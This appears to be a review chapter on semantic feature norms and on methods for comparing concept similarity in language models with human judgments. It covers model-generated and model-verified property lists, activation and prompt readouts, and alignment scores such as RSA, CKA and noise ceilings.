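|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiger | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Dog | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Canoe | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

In a table of ones and zeros, the cosine similarity of two concepts is the number of properties they share, divided by the square root of the product of how many each one has. The tiger and the dog share none, so their similarity is 0, the same as for the tiger and the canoe.

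But tigers breathe and dogs have fur. If raters verify every cell, these two zeros become ones. The tiger and the dog then each have three properties and share two, so their similarity is 2 / √(3 × 3), or 0.67. The canoe's similarity to both stays at 0.

Devereux and colleagues scored each property by the number of people who listed it, instead of giving it a 1, which gives more weight to properties that come to mind easily.

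### What people leave out

People tend to list what sets a thing apart and leave out what is obvious. Of the 30 people who described a turtle for the CSLB norms, 23 wrote that it has a shell, but only ten that it is an animal and three that it eats. If a property needed at least five mentions to be kept, eating would be dropped from the turtle's list. Computing similarity from the lists counts missing properties as false, so turtles would be treated as not eating.

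The properties people leave out are often the ones a concept shares with many others. Suresh, Mukherjee and Rogers point out, for example, that people rarely write that tigers breathe or have DNA. Tigers share these properties with all other animals, so lists without them make broad groups look less coherent than people know them to be.

Distinctiveness may only partly explain which properties people list. *Principled connections guide semantic feature production* notes that people say scissors cut things but tend not to mention the handles. It proposes that people first recall properties they connect with being a normal thing of that kind, as they connect having four wheels with being a normal car. On either account, people may know that a property is true and still not list it.

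The choice of concepts can also make a common property look rare. The dandelion was the only flower in the McRae norms, so "is a flower" seemed unique to dandelions. Devereux and colleagues added daisies, buttercups and other flowers to fix this.

### GPT-3's lists for 1,854 objects

Before language models could write usable lists, researchers predicted properties from word embeddings. Derby, Miller and Devereux (2019), in *Feature2Vec*, placed properties in a word embedding space learned from web text, then described a new word by the properties nearest to it. For concepts left out of training, about 44% of the predicted properties matched the CSLB norms. Derby and colleagues note that the other predictions may still be correct, because the norms are incomplete. Some were clearly wrong, such as the prediction that an avocado is red.

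Hansen and Hebart (2022), in *Semantic features of object concepts generated with GPT-3*, asked GPT-3 directly for lists of properties. They showed it three example questions with answers from the McRae norms, then asked for the properties of one of the 1,854 objects in THINGS. They repeated this 30 times with different examples and combined the answers, as a researcher would with answers from 30 people.

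GPT-3 produced about 102 properties per object. Hansen and Hebart then removed those that rarely came up for an object, which left 67:

| Norms | Concepts | Properties per concept | Correlation with human similarities |
|---|---|---|---|
| McRae | 541 | 13 | 0.56 |
| CSLB | 638 | 36 | 0.63 |
| GPT-3 | 1,854 | 67 | 0.62 |

The last column uses similarities from the THINGS judgments for the 317 concepts in all three sets. GPT-3's lists predicted these similarities about as well as the better of the two human sets and mostly explained the same part of the variation. The numbers of properties are harder to compare because each set has its own cutoff.

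Hansen and Hebart also sorted samples of the properties by type. Encyclopedic facts were the most common type for both people and GPT-3, and perceptual properties were less common. GPT-3 listed more properties describing what things are for than the CSLB participants did. The resulting maps also differed slightly. For example, farm animals formed a group in the map from GPT-3's lists but were more scattered in the CSLB map.

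This was an impressive result for a model from 2020, but the prompt included examples, and Hansen and Hebart acknowledge that GPT-3 may have been imitating the way people list properties. Its mix of property types was closer to the mix in the McRae norms, which supplied the examples, than to the mix in the CSLB norms.

### Models as raters

A model can also do the second phase. Suresh, Mukherjee and Rogers asked FLAN-T5 XXL, an open model from Google, whether each of the Leuven properties was true of each concept. This time they included pairs that cross the two groups, which brought the total to 597,670 questions.

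They counted a pair as true only if all four human raters had accepted it. The hit rate is the share of true pairs that the model accepts, and the false-alarm rate is the share of the other pairs that it accepts. A measure called d′ combines them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z converts a rate into a position on a standard bell curve. d′ is 0 if a model accepts true and false pairs equally often, and rises as the model gets better at telling them apart.

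| Pairs | Hit rate | False-alarm rate | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 76% | 10% | 2.11 |
| Animals | 70% | 19% | 1.48 |
| Artifacts | 77% | 11% | 2.10 |

Some of the model's mistakes were absurd, such as its answer that a horse doesn't have eyes. Other apparent mistakes came from the human data. FLAN-T5 accepted that a dog "can become dirty", but not all the raters had. Suresh, Mukherjee and Rogers count the model's denial that roosters lay eggs as a failure, although the model was right. The strict definition of a true pair also inflates the false alarms, because a property counts as false even if three of the four raters accepted it. But FLAN-T5 still accepted 13% of the animal pairs that all four raters rejected.

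The model's table was still useful for predicting similarity. The researchers tested how often each table predicted the majority's choice on reference triplets of words. The human table did better when both options were close to the reference, and the model's table did better when both were distant. Part of the model's advantage arose because nobody had asked the human raters about properties shared by animals and artifacts, but its table also did better on distant comparisons within each group. Combining the two tables gave good predictions at both distances.

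Verification also improves a model's own lists. In *Conceptual structure coheres in human cognition but not in large language models* (Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2023), GPT-3 listed properties for 30 tools, reptiles and amphibians. Its lists filled 786 of the 17,400 cells in the table. When the researchers asked GPT-3 about every cell, the number rose to 7,845, and the resulting map was closer to the human one. Two other tasks gave noticeably different maps of GPT-3's concepts.

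Mukherjee, Suresh and Rogers used human norms to correct a model's answers. They were responding to errors like GPT-3's claim that alligators can be used to suck up dust. Their method relies on the fact that properties come in bundles, so that things with feathers usually have wings and beaks too:

1. Compress the human table into about ten patterns of properties that tend to occur together.
2. Ask FLAN-T5 which properties are true of a new concept.
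3. Find the mixture of patterns that best fits its answers.
4. Use this mixture to predict all of the concept's properties.

For example, if the model attributes feathers and wings to a bird but not a beak, the patterns can add the beak. The corrected lists matched human answers better than the raw ones, with larger gains for animals than for tools. The lists still improved somewhat when the researchers withheld up to 70% of the human data. This is a sensible way to save labour, but a corrected list is weaker evidence about the model's own concepts because human data was used to correct it.

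### NOVA: human properties, model answers

Suresh, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) combined the two kinds of work on a larger scale in *AI-enhanced semantic feature norms for 786 concepts*. People supplied the properties for their norms, called NOVA, and models did most of the verification. Fifty people each listed properties for up to 75 words. The researchers merged near-identical phrases, which left about 20,000 properties, and kept a random 8,200 of them. Pairing these with the 786 concepts gave about 6.4 million pairs to check.

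To choose a model, the researchers collected at least five human answers on each of 10,545 pairs. People disagreed about roughly 40% of the pairs, so the researchers tested the models on the 6,122 with unanimous answers. GPT-4o was the best single model. FLAN-T5 produced too many yes answers, so the researchers ran it first and used GPT-4o to check every yes. This combination reached a d′ above 3, better than GPT-4o alone.

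That is a good score, but it doesn't determine how many false properties got into the table. A model can have a d′ of 3 by accepting 94% of true pairs and 7% of false ones, or by accepting 75% of true pairs and 1% of false ones. If 7,500 of the 8,200 properties are false of a concept, the first model would add 525 false properties and the second would add 75.

The difference matters because NOVA has about 700 properties per concept, compared with about 20 in the human lists. Suresh and colleagues conclude that people may know much more about concepts than earlier norms suggested, but accept that false positives could explain some of the increase. The second check may also have removed few pairs from the full table. FLAN-T5 accepted 534,010 pairs, about 680 per concept, so GPT-4o can't have rejected many if the final average was about 700.

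The researchers then tested NOVA on 1,424 reference triplets, chosen because NOVA and the original human lists differed on them. For example, an accordion was closer to a flute than to a geyser in NOVA, but closer to the geyser in the human lists. When 31 students judged the triplets, their majority choice matched NOVA on 86.2% and the human lists on the other 13.8%. FastText, a set of word embeddings learned from text, matched the students on 60.4%.

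The researchers selected triplets where the two tables differed most, so the 86.2% doesn't measure NOVA's accuracy on ordinary comparisons. The human lists also drew on fewer than five people per concept on average, because there were only 50 participants and each saw at most 75 words. The McRae and CSLB norms used 30 people per concept. The test is convincing evidence that filling in unlisted properties helps, but it doesn't show that NOVA would beat norms with more participants or human verification.

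### Concepts or common text?

A model could write "has stripes" for a tiger because it has seen many sentences about striped tigers. Even if the model's similarities match people's, this explanation is still possible. *Semantic feature norms* (Kivisaari, Hultén and colleagues, 2023) found that norms derived from text and norms from people give largely similar information about how concrete objects are related. The McRae and CSLB norms are also public, so a model may have seen them in training.

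People learn many facts from text too, so a model that learned a property from text may still have the concept. A more useful question is whether the model can apply the property beyond familiar sentences. Verification tests this better than listing does because it includes questions that people rarely write about, such as whether a car is eaten. A model that accepts the right pairs, rejects the absurd ones and gives the same answers when the wording changes is doing more than repeating a common description. By this standard, GPT-3's lists of objects were weak evidence about its concepts, and its mistake about alligators counted against it.

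Free lists are better evidence than similarity judgments of which properties a model brings up unprompted. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) gave 21 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, the instructions from two earlier human studies of abstract words such as "justice". For the first study, each model listed four properties for each of 293 words, ten times. The researchers sorted the properties into four types: sensory and motor experience, emotions and other internal states, social content, and verbal associations.

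For each type of property, they measured whether the words that often prompted it in people also often prompted it in the models. The best model's correlation with people averaged about 0.37, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people. In the second study, the figures were 0.33 and 0.91. Models listed more verbal associations than people did, and fewer emotions and internal states. Larger models were not reliably closer to people, and the models resembled one another much more than they resembled people.

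The same models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate words on named dimensions such as emotion. The best reached a correlation of 0.76, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.89. Much of the information was therefore available to the models, even though they didn't use it as people do when listing properties. Their lists look like evidence that they repeat common associations, but omitting a property doesn't prove that a model lacks the information, just as it doesn't for a person.

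## Getting similarities out of a model

Researchers can compute similarities from a model's activations, which are the numbers it produces at each layer, or they can ask the model which things are alike. Each method is called a readout, and the two can give different results for the same model.

Linhardt, Neuhäuser and colleagues (2025), in *Cat, Rat, Meow*, used both readouts on 2,539 reference triplets of words that people had also judged. One triplet asked whether "rat" or "meow" is closer in meaning to "cat". In the first readout, the model's choice was the word whose embedding had the higher cosine similarity to the embedding of "cat". In the second, the researchers put the question to the model in words. The table shows how often some of the models matched the majority of people:

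| Model | Activations (best layer) | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 80% | 44% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 80% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 81% | 69% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 79% | 79% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 82% | 83% |

Guessing would give 50%, and the average person matched the majority 82% of the time. The activations of the two smallest models matched the majority almost as often as a person would, but their answers were no better than guesses. In contrast, a 7-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before it answers, scored higher from its answers (80%) than from its activations (71%). A low score from either activations or answers alone therefore doesn't prove that the model lacks the information.

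### Choosing the activations

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes an embedding for every token at every layer. Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, so even a one-token word has 32 embeddings in each sentence.

The best layer differs between models. In OpenELM 1.1B, agreement with people rose almost steadily until the last third of the network, while in Gemma 2 2B it peaked twice. Linhardt and colleagues reported the best layer for each model. This slightly inflates the models' scores, because the same triplets determine both the layer and the score. Choosing the layer with one set of items and testing it on another is safer.

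Researchers also need a rule for words that are split into several tokens. Most current language models process text from left to right, so only a word's last token can carry information about the whole word. Linhardt and colleagues used the last token, but researchers can also average over all of the word's tokens.

For whole sentences, this choice can matter a lot. *Lost in State Space* (2026) compared ten unrelated sentences, on topics such as cats and quantum mechanics, in Mamba, a language model that compresses what it has processed into a running state. The final states had an average cosine similarity of 0.9999, as if all ten sentences meant the same thing. Averaging the model's outputs over all the tokens in each sentence instead gave an average similarity of 0.45.

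A word's embedding depends on the surrounding text, so "bat" has a different embedding in a sentence about caves than in one about baseball. Researchers can enter a word alone, put it in a question about its meaning, or average its embeddings over many sentences. In a left-to-right model, an instruction can affect a word's embedding only if it comes before the word.

The last choice is how to calculate similarity. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (2025) used dot products to find the odd one out among three images. Unlike cosine similarity, dot products favour long vectors. In the first invented coordinates for the three pictures, the dog is at (4, 0), the canoe at (0, 4) and the horse cart at (2, 3). The dot product is 8 for the dog and the cart and 12 for the canoe and the cart, so the dog is the odd one out. Doubling the length of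 the dog's vector to (8, 0) would raise its dot product with the cart to 16, making the canoe the odd one out. With cosine similarity, the dog is the odd one out in both cases.

### Why all words can look alike

The embeddings in a language model often point in roughly the same direction, a property called anisotropy. Each embedding has a large component shared with all the others and a smaller one specific to the word. The shared component can bring every cosine similarity close to 1.

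To see how, add a third coordinate to the three pictures and set it to 20 for all of them. Mean-centering then subtracts the average embedding of the set from each embedding:

| Pair | Original | With the shared 20 | After centering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canoe and cart | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| Dog and cart | 0.55 | 0.98 | −0.76 |
| Dog and canoe | 0 | 0.96 | −0.99 |

The shared coordinate doesn't distinguish the pictures, but it makes the pictures in all three pairs look nearly identical. Centering removes it and spreads the similarity values out again. It doesn't restore the original values, because it also subtracts the average amounts of animal and vehicle, so the result depends on the other items in the set. If the set also contained many teapots, with no animal or vehicle in them, the dog and the cart would come out more similar.

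Real embeddings show the same problem. According to *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026), the typical distance between a token's embedding and the average embedding in GPT-2 is about 0.8 times the length of the average embedding in early and middle layers. It falls to 0.3 times in the last layer. Call this ratio r. If the specific components of two unrelated words are at right angles to each other and to the average, and equally long, then

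cos = 1 / (1 + r²)

This gives 0.61 when r is 0.8 and 0.92 when r is 0.3, so two unrelated words would look very similar in the last layer.

*Rethinking Pivot Programming Languages in Code Language Models* (2026) uses two checks for anisotropy at each layer. One is the average cosine similarity of 10,000 random pairs. The other is the length of the average embedding divided by the average length of the embeddings. Values near 1 on either check suggest anisotropy.

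Centering usually helps, but not always. Linhardt and colleagues found small gains in most models. In *Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026), a study of how a language model represents demographic groups, centering raised the overall correlation from 0.19 to 0.30 but lowered the correlation within all three types of group where the researchers tried it. Only those within-type comparisons mattered for their question, so they decided not to center.

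### Choosing how to ask

Prompted answers avoid these choices but introduce others, starting with the wording of the prompt. Linhardt and colleagues tried giving models the same question as people, which asked which of two words was closer in meaning to a third. Most models scored close to zero because they didn't reply in a form the scoring program accepted. Adding "Answer with exactly one word" fixed this for most of them, but Phi-3.5-mini also needed to be told not to answer in a full sentence. Giving people and models identical instructions can therefore make the comparison less fair.

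The format of the options can also affect a model's answers. In *What Looks Like a Capability Limit in Vision-Language Models*, Frontera Del Valle (2026) asked Qwen3-VL-4B which of nine locations in a photograph contained a named object. The model was right 68.5% of the time when the options were in English and 20.0% when they were pixel coordinates.

A model may also favour an option because of its position. In Linhardt and colleagues' triplets, the human choice came first 70% of the time, so a model that always picked the first word would score 70%. The usual remedy is to swap the order in half the trials, but this can hide the bias instead of removing it. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, Won, Jang and Kim (2026) gave nine models 18 dilemmas about values, each with two options labelled A and B. On one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 40 trials, 20 in each order, so it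 chose each option half the time, as if it were indifferent between them.

When Won and colleagues ran Opus through Anthropic's command-line tool, it mostly chose the same letter in both orders of the options on 61% of the dilemmas. The share fell to 39% through the developer interface, and to 22% when they also turned on reasoning. A model that chose at random would do this on about 34%. The dilemmas didn't ask for similarity judgments, but any task with two labelled options could have the same problem. In a reference triplet task, a model that kept choosing the same letter would seem to find both items equally similar to the reference. Researchers can detect this by measuring how often the letter stays the same when the order changes, and reporting the result would let readers check for it too.

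Sampling temperature controls how random a model's answers are. At zero, the model always picks the most probable next token, so repeating a question adds almost nothing. Higher temperatures give varied answers, but the variation need not resemble differences between people. In *Measuring Alignment between Human and Artificial Intelligence with Representational Similarity Analysis*, Ogg and Wolmetz (2024) had GPT-4 rate the similarity of pairs drawn from 67 words. They set the temperature to 1.0 and gave the model different surnames and titles to simulate different participants. The simulated participants still agreed with one another more than real people did, so repeated runs of one model are not equivalent to the same number of human participants.

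Finally, researchers must decide whether to count refusals and unusable answers as wrong, leave them out or ask again. Counting them as wrong makes the score depend on the model's ability to follow instructions as well as its knowledge of similarity. Leaving them out can bias the results if a model fails more often on some words than on others.

### Do a model's answers match its activations?

With an open model, unlike with a person, researchers can check how well answers reveal the concept space behind them, because they have access to the activations too. Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026), in *From Associations to Activations*, did this with eight language models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. They used 5,000 common English nouns and ran more than 17.5 million trials of two tasks:

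- **Forced choice:** the model received a noun, called the cue, and picked the two most similar or closely related nouns from a list of 16. Each cue had 313 trials, so that every other noun appeared as an option once.
- **Free association:** the model listed five words that the cue brought to mind. Each cue had 126 trials.

For each task, the researchers made a table with a row for every cue and a column for every response. They weighted the cells by how much more often a cue and a response occurred together than chance would predict:

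weight = max(0, log [P(cue, response) / (P(cue) · P(response))])

This gives less weight to words that a model picks for almost any cue. The cosine similarity between two cues' rows then measures how alike the cues are. "Dog" and "wolf" count as similar if they lead to the same responses, even if the model never picks one in response to the other.

Schiekiera and colleagues then calculated similarities from the centered activations at each layer. They correlated these with the similarities from the answers over 500,000 pairs of nouns, a method called representational similarity analysis. For comparison, they did the same with similarities from other sources:

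| Source of the similarities | Mean correlation with the model's activations |
|---|---|
| Activations of the other seven models | 0.74 |
| The model's forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText word embeddings | 0.20 |
| The model's free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT, an older language model | 0.11 |

These are averages over all layers, all eight models and four ways of extracting the activations. The extraction method made a clear difference:

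| Text around the noun | Forced choice | Free association |
|---|---|---|
| 50 natural sentences, averaged | 0.35 | 0.14 |
| A question about the noun's meaning | 0.43 | 0.18 |
| The forced-choice instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 |
| The free-association instructions | 0.46 | 0.20 |

The extraction method also changed which layer matched the forced choices best. The best layer was about 30% of the way through the network on average with the three prompts that focused on the noun, and about 72% of the way through with natural sentences. Schiekiera and colleagues suggest that this difference arises because averaging over many sentences mixes a word's different senses and topics. Because the best layer depends on the extraction method, any claim about which layer holds a model's concepts should specify the method used.

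### Why forced choice did better

Schiekiera and colleagues attribute the advantage of forced choice to its denser table. Each cue had about 610 usable responses spread over 5,000 columns. Even if a model picked at random, the rows for two cues would share about 74 responses, so a higher or lower number is informative even for weakly related cues.

In free association, each cue led to only about 22 different words, although a model produced about 18,600 different words across all cues. If each cue's words were drawn at random, two cues would share 0.03 words on average. Real associations overlap more than random ones, but many pairs of cues will still share no words and get a similarity of zero. If "dog" has zero similarity to both "canoe" and "teapot", the data can't show which of the two is more like a dog.

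The results for close neighbours support this explanation. When the researchers compared each noun's five nearest neighbours in the answers and the activations, the overlap was 20% for forced choice and 18% for free association. With 200 neighbours, the overlap rose to 29% for forced choice, but the overlap for free association was highest with five. Free association seems to capture a word's strongest links almost as well as forced choice does, but to miss the weaker ones.

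Density may not explain the whole difference, because the tasks also differ. Forced choice requires a comparison, while free association calls for whatever comes to mind first. Neither task measures only similarity. For instance, an example in the forced-choice prompt gave "cat" and "leash" as the right answers for "dog", although a leash is related to a dog rather than similar to one.

### What this means for closed models

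Outsiders can see only the answers of closed models such as GPT and Claude. Schiekiera and colleagues propose forced choice as a way to study the internal similarities of such models. But a correlation of 0.43 means that a model's answers account for only about 18% of the variation in its internal similarities. The activations of seven other models predicted those similarities much better than the model's own answers did.

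The forced choices did contain information specific to each model, since a classifier could use them to identify with 99.96% accuracy which of the eight models had produced a set of similarities. But this could partly reflect how each model tends to answer rather than differences in the activations. When the researchers predicted a model's internal similarities from FastText, BERT and the other models' activations, adding its forced choices explained only about 2 percentage points more of the variation.

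The match might be closer in the largest models, since Linhardt and colleagues found that answers improve with size, but outsiders can't check this for a closed model. A closed model's answers are good evidence of how it will behave as a rater, but much weaker evidence of how it organizes concepts internally.

### How prompts reshape the concept space

A model's internal similarities depend on the prompt. Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, gave six models the same texts or images with different questions, such as what a story's topic was or what emotion it expressed. The activations differed little between prompts in early layers and much more in later ones. In the later layers, items also grouped increasingly by the attribute in the question, so stories with the same emotion moved closer together when the question was about emotion.

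Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested what kind of change this was by trying to turn the activations from one prompt into those from another with increasingly flexible transformations. Shifting every item by the same amount explained the largest share of the change. But shifts and rotations preserve the distances between items, so they can't change which items are closest together. To come close to the new arrangement, the researchers needed an affine transformation, which can also stretch and skew the space.

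They then kept the original prompt but replaced a model's activations at one layer with the transformed ones. The model's output moved towards an answer to the other question, so the changes in activations affect behaviour. However, the researchers took the activations from the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers, so some of the grouping may reflect the answer the model is about to give rather than a change in how it represents the item.

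Song, Lepori and Pavlick (2026), in *Linguistic Context Recodes Visual Representations in Vision-Language Models*, avoided this problem by measuring activations at the image itself. They used 36 pictures that combined six shapes with six colours, and asked about either the shape or the colour. Similarities followed shape more than colour with both questions, but they followed colour more closely and shape less closely when the question was about colour than when it was about shape. The question changed the weights of the two attributes, much as attention does in Nosofsky's account of human similarity.

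Prompts don't always have such orderly effects. Gonzalez-Gutierrez and Hovy (2025), in *Do Prompts Reshape Representations?*, tested three older models: BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2. They trained classifiers to identify properties such as a review's sentiment from the models' embeddings. Prompts about the relevant property did not consistently help the classifiers more than unrelated prompts or strings of random words. This doesn't necessarily conflict with the newer results, because a classifier can find information that has little influence on overall similarity. But it means researchers should check an instruction's effect in each model.

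### What a study needs to report

Another team can repeat a readout only if it knows all of these choices. Schiekiera and colleagues' study is a good example of the detail required:

| Setting | What Schiekiera and colleagues did |
|---|---|
| Layer | Analysed every layer after the initial token embeddings |
| Token rule | Averaged all tokens of the noun, at its last occurrence in the prompt |
| Surrounding text | Compared four kinds, with the prompts given in full |
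| Centering | Subtracted the average over all 5,000 nouns, separately for each model, layer and kind of text |
| Similarity function | Cosine |
| Wording | Published both task prompts, including their examples |
| Order of options | Shuffled the nouns with a fixed random seed for each cue |
| Sampling | Most probable token for forced choice; temperature 0.7 for free association |
| Unusable answers | For forced choice, one corrective prompt, then up to five retries at temperature 0.5; excluded what remained |
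| Repeats | One trial per list of 16 in forced choice; 126 per cue in free association |

Studies should also report the rate of unusable answers before and after any retries. In forced choice, one of the eight models followed the instructions in only 62% of trials at first and in 99% after retries.

For closed models, a study should also give the exact version, the dates of testing, the reasoning setting and whether the researchers used an app or the developer interface. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) tested models through consumer apps, which hide the system prompt, the sampling settings and how the company routes requests between versions. The researchers didn't record the exact version in every session, so they couldn't rule out version changes as the cause of some of the differences they found.

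## Scoring the agreement between a model and people

Researchers can use a score to summarize how well a model's similarities agree with people's. Each score leaves something out, so a model can look close to people on one score but not on another.

### Matching people's choices

Zero-shot odd-one-out accuracy is the share of triplets on which the model's odd one out is the one that a person picked:

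accuracy = triplets with the same odd one out / all triplets

"Zero-shot" means that the similarities come from the model without any fitting to human data. Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested 20 vision models on the THINGS judgments. One of them, an image classifier called ViT-L/16, scored 53.7%, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

Accuracy ignores how close a decision was, so a narrow miss counts the same as a wide one.

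McFadden's R² takes this into account by scoring the probabilities that a model gives to people's choices:

R² = 1 − L(model) / L(guessing), where L = −Σ log P(the option that the person chose)

L is small when the model gives high probabilities to the options that people chose. R² is 0 for a model that does no better than guessing, and it can be negative for a model that is confident and wrong. Suppose that ten people judge the dog, the canoe and the horse cart, and that two models predict their choices with the probabilities from the earlier worked example:

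| | Dog | Canoe | Cart | Accuracy | R² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's choices | 5 | 4 | 1 | | |
| Model A | 37.8% | 37.4% | 24.8% | 50% | 0.07 |
| Model B | 51.6% | 47.2% | 1.2% | 50% | 0.02 |

Both models pick the dog, so they have the same accuracy. Model B has the lower R² because it gave the cart, which one person chose, a probability of only 1.2%. Even a model that predicted exactly 50%, 40% and 10% would get an R² of only 0.14, so a low value doesn't necessarily mean a poor fit. *Evaluating alignment between humans and neural network representations in image-based learning tasks* (Demircan, Saanum and colleagues, 2023) used this score for the choices people made while learning about THINGS images.

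Researchers usually turn similarities into probabilities with the softmax rule, but they first have to choose a scale for the similarities. Cosine similarities lie between −1 and 1, so without rescaling, the rule can't give any option a probability above 79%. The choice of scale affects R² but not accuracy.

### The noise ceiling

People disagree about many triplets, so a model that gives one answer per triplet can't match everyone. Its accuracy is highest when it gives the most common answer to each triplet. The noise ceiling is an estimate of this maximum accuracy.

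For THINGS, the estimates come from sets of 1,000 triplets that many people judged, about 30 per triplet in the set that Avitan and Golan used:

| Source | Noise ceiling |
|---|---|
| Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues | 66.7% |
| Muttenthaler, Dippel and colleagues | 67.2% |
| Avitan and Golan | 67.8% |
| Hebart and colleagues, three sets of triplets | 67.7%, 68.7% and 68.9% |

The estimates differ partly because they can be calculated in more than one way. Hebart and colleagues averaged the share of votes that went to the most popular answer. They note that this is slightly too high, because the most popular answer in a sample is popular partly by luck. If 30 people all guessed at random, the winning option would get about 42% of the votes on average.

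Avitan and Golan avoided this by leaving one person out at a time. They found the most common answer among the other 29 people, checked whether the person's own answer matched it, and averaged over all people and triplets. If everyone guessed, this method would correctly give 33.3%.

The ceiling makes it possible to express a score as a share of the range that a model could reach:

normalized score = (accuracy − chance) / (ceiling − chance)

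Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues fitted a model to the THINGS judgments, and it reached 61.7% on test data. With their ceiling, that is

(61.7 − 33.3) / (66.7 − 33.3) = 0.85,

or 85% of the reachable range. Simply dividing 61.7 by 66.7 would give 93%, but by that method a model that guessed would get 50%. The normalized score also depends on which ceiling one uses. With 68.9%, the same model reaches only 80% of the range.

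This ceiling applies to models that predict the same answer for every person. A model of one person could score higher, since people's judgments match their own earlier judgments better than they match other people's.

### How a model can beat human agreement

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues trained several vision models on simulated human judgments, and these models seem to agree with the majority of people more often than an individual person does. On the coarse triplets in Levels, the models matched the majority 65.7% to 68.6% of the time, while one person's answer matched the majority of the others 61.9% of the time.

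The reason is that a majority answer is less noisy than one person's answer. Suppose each of five people has a 60% chance of picking the dog and a 40% chance of picking the canoe. A model that always picks the dog will match the majority of the five 68% of the time, but each person will match the majority of the other four only 53% of the time, if ties count as half a match.

A score above human agreement therefore means that the model is closer to the consensus than a typical person is, not that it has passed the noise ceiling. In the example, the model would match a single person's answer 60% of the time, and no other model could do better. Researchers who want to compare a model with a person should score both against the same thing, such as the majority answer of a separate group of people.

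### Correlating similarity matrices

Representational similarity analysis (RSA) correlates people's similarities with the model's over all the pairs in a set. With Spearman's correlation, only the order of the pairs matters:

ρ = 1 − 6 Σ d² / (N(N² − 1))

N is the number of pairs and d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. The formula assumes that no pairs are tied. Four items make six pairs, and here are some invented ranks, with 1 for the most similar pair:

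| Pair | People | Model | d² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse and elephant | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Scooter and bus | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| Mouse and scooter | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Elephant and bus | 4 | 6 | 4 |
| Elephant and scooter | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Mouse and bus | 6 | 5 | 1 |

The last column adds up to 8, so ρ = 1 − 48/210 = 0.77.

Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues prefer Spearman's correlation because similarities from people and models are on different scales. Some studies instead use Pearson's correlation, which reflects the size of the differences but drops if the relation between the two scales is curved.

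RSA ignores the overall level of the similarities. A model that rates every pair between 0.90 and 0.99 can still get a perfect score if the order is right. RSA also doesn't show where the disagreements are, and pairs from different categories usually dominate the result. Takahashi, Sasaki and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Fine- and Coarse-grained Structural Correspondences Between Deep Neural Networks*, sorted 1,283 THINGS concepts into 20 categories. If the categories were equally large, only about 5% of the pairs would be within a category. A model could get a high correlation by separating animals from vehicles, even if its similarities among animals didn't match people's at all. Computing RSA within each category is a simple check for this.

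### Fitting one map onto another

Procrustes alignment compares the positions of the items themselves. It centers both maps, gives them the same overall size, and then rotates, flips and rescales one map to bring each item as close as possible to its counterpart. The score is the mismatch that remains:

mismatch = min ‖X − sYR‖²

X and Y hold the coordinates of the items in the two maps, R is a rotation or reflection, s is a scaling factor, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of the squared entries. Both maps start with a sum of squares of 1, so the mismatch ranges from 0 to 1, where 0 means the maps have the same shape.

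Centered kernel alignment (CKA) also starts from centered maps, but it needs no search for a rotation. Demircan and colleagues used the linear version:

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ ‖YᵀY‖)

XᵀY is a table showing how strongly each dimension of one map varies with each dimension of the other. CKA is 1 if the maps have the same shape and 0 if they have no linear relation. It works directly on maps with different numbers of dimensions, whereas Procrustes alignment requires adding empty dimensions to the smaller one.

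Both scores ignore position, orientation and overall size, but they react differently when a model gets the proportions wrong. Suppose that people place the four items at the corners of a square, with kind (animal or vehicle) on one axis and size on the other:

| | People | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mouse | (−1, −1) | (−2, −1) | (−2, 0) |
| Elephant | (−1, 1) | (−2, 1) | (−2, 0) |
| Scooter | (1, −1) | (2, −1) | (2, 0) |
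| Bus | (1, 1) | (2, 1) | (2, 0) |

Model C doubles the differences in kind, and model D leaves out size altogether. Their scores are:

| | RSA on distances | Procrustes mismatch | CKA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0.87 | 0.10 | 0.86 |
| Model D | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.71 |

Model D doesn't distinguish a mouse from an elephant, but its CKA is still 0.71. CKA gives most weight to the directions in which items differ most, so a model can score well by getting one or two major distinctions right.

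Procrustes alignment lets researchers look at the mismatch for each item. Suresh and colleagues used the method to find concepts for the triplets that tested NOVA against the human property lists.

### Matching without labels

The scores so far all rely on knowing that the dog in one map corresponds to the dog in the other. Unsupervised alignment matches the items using only the distances within each map, and researchers then check how many matches are correct.

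The usual method is Gromov-Wasserstein optimal transport. It looks for a table of matches Γ that minimizes

Σ (D_ij − D′_kl)² Γ_ik Γ_jl

D contains the distances between items in the human map, and D′ contains the distances between items in the model's map. Γ_ik is the strength of the match between human item i and model item k, and the strengths of each item's matches add up to the same total. The sum is large if i and j are close together in the human map but their matches, k and l, are far apart in the model's map.

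The search can get stuck in poor solutions, so Takahashi and colleagues ran it 500 times with different settings and random starts, and took the solution with the smallest sum. The matching rate is the share of items whose strongest match is the correct one. With 1,854 objects, matching at random would give a rate of about 0.05%. They also calculated a category matching rate, which counts a match as correct if the matched item is in the right category. They used both rates to compare how well different kinds of vision model capture fine and broad distinctions.

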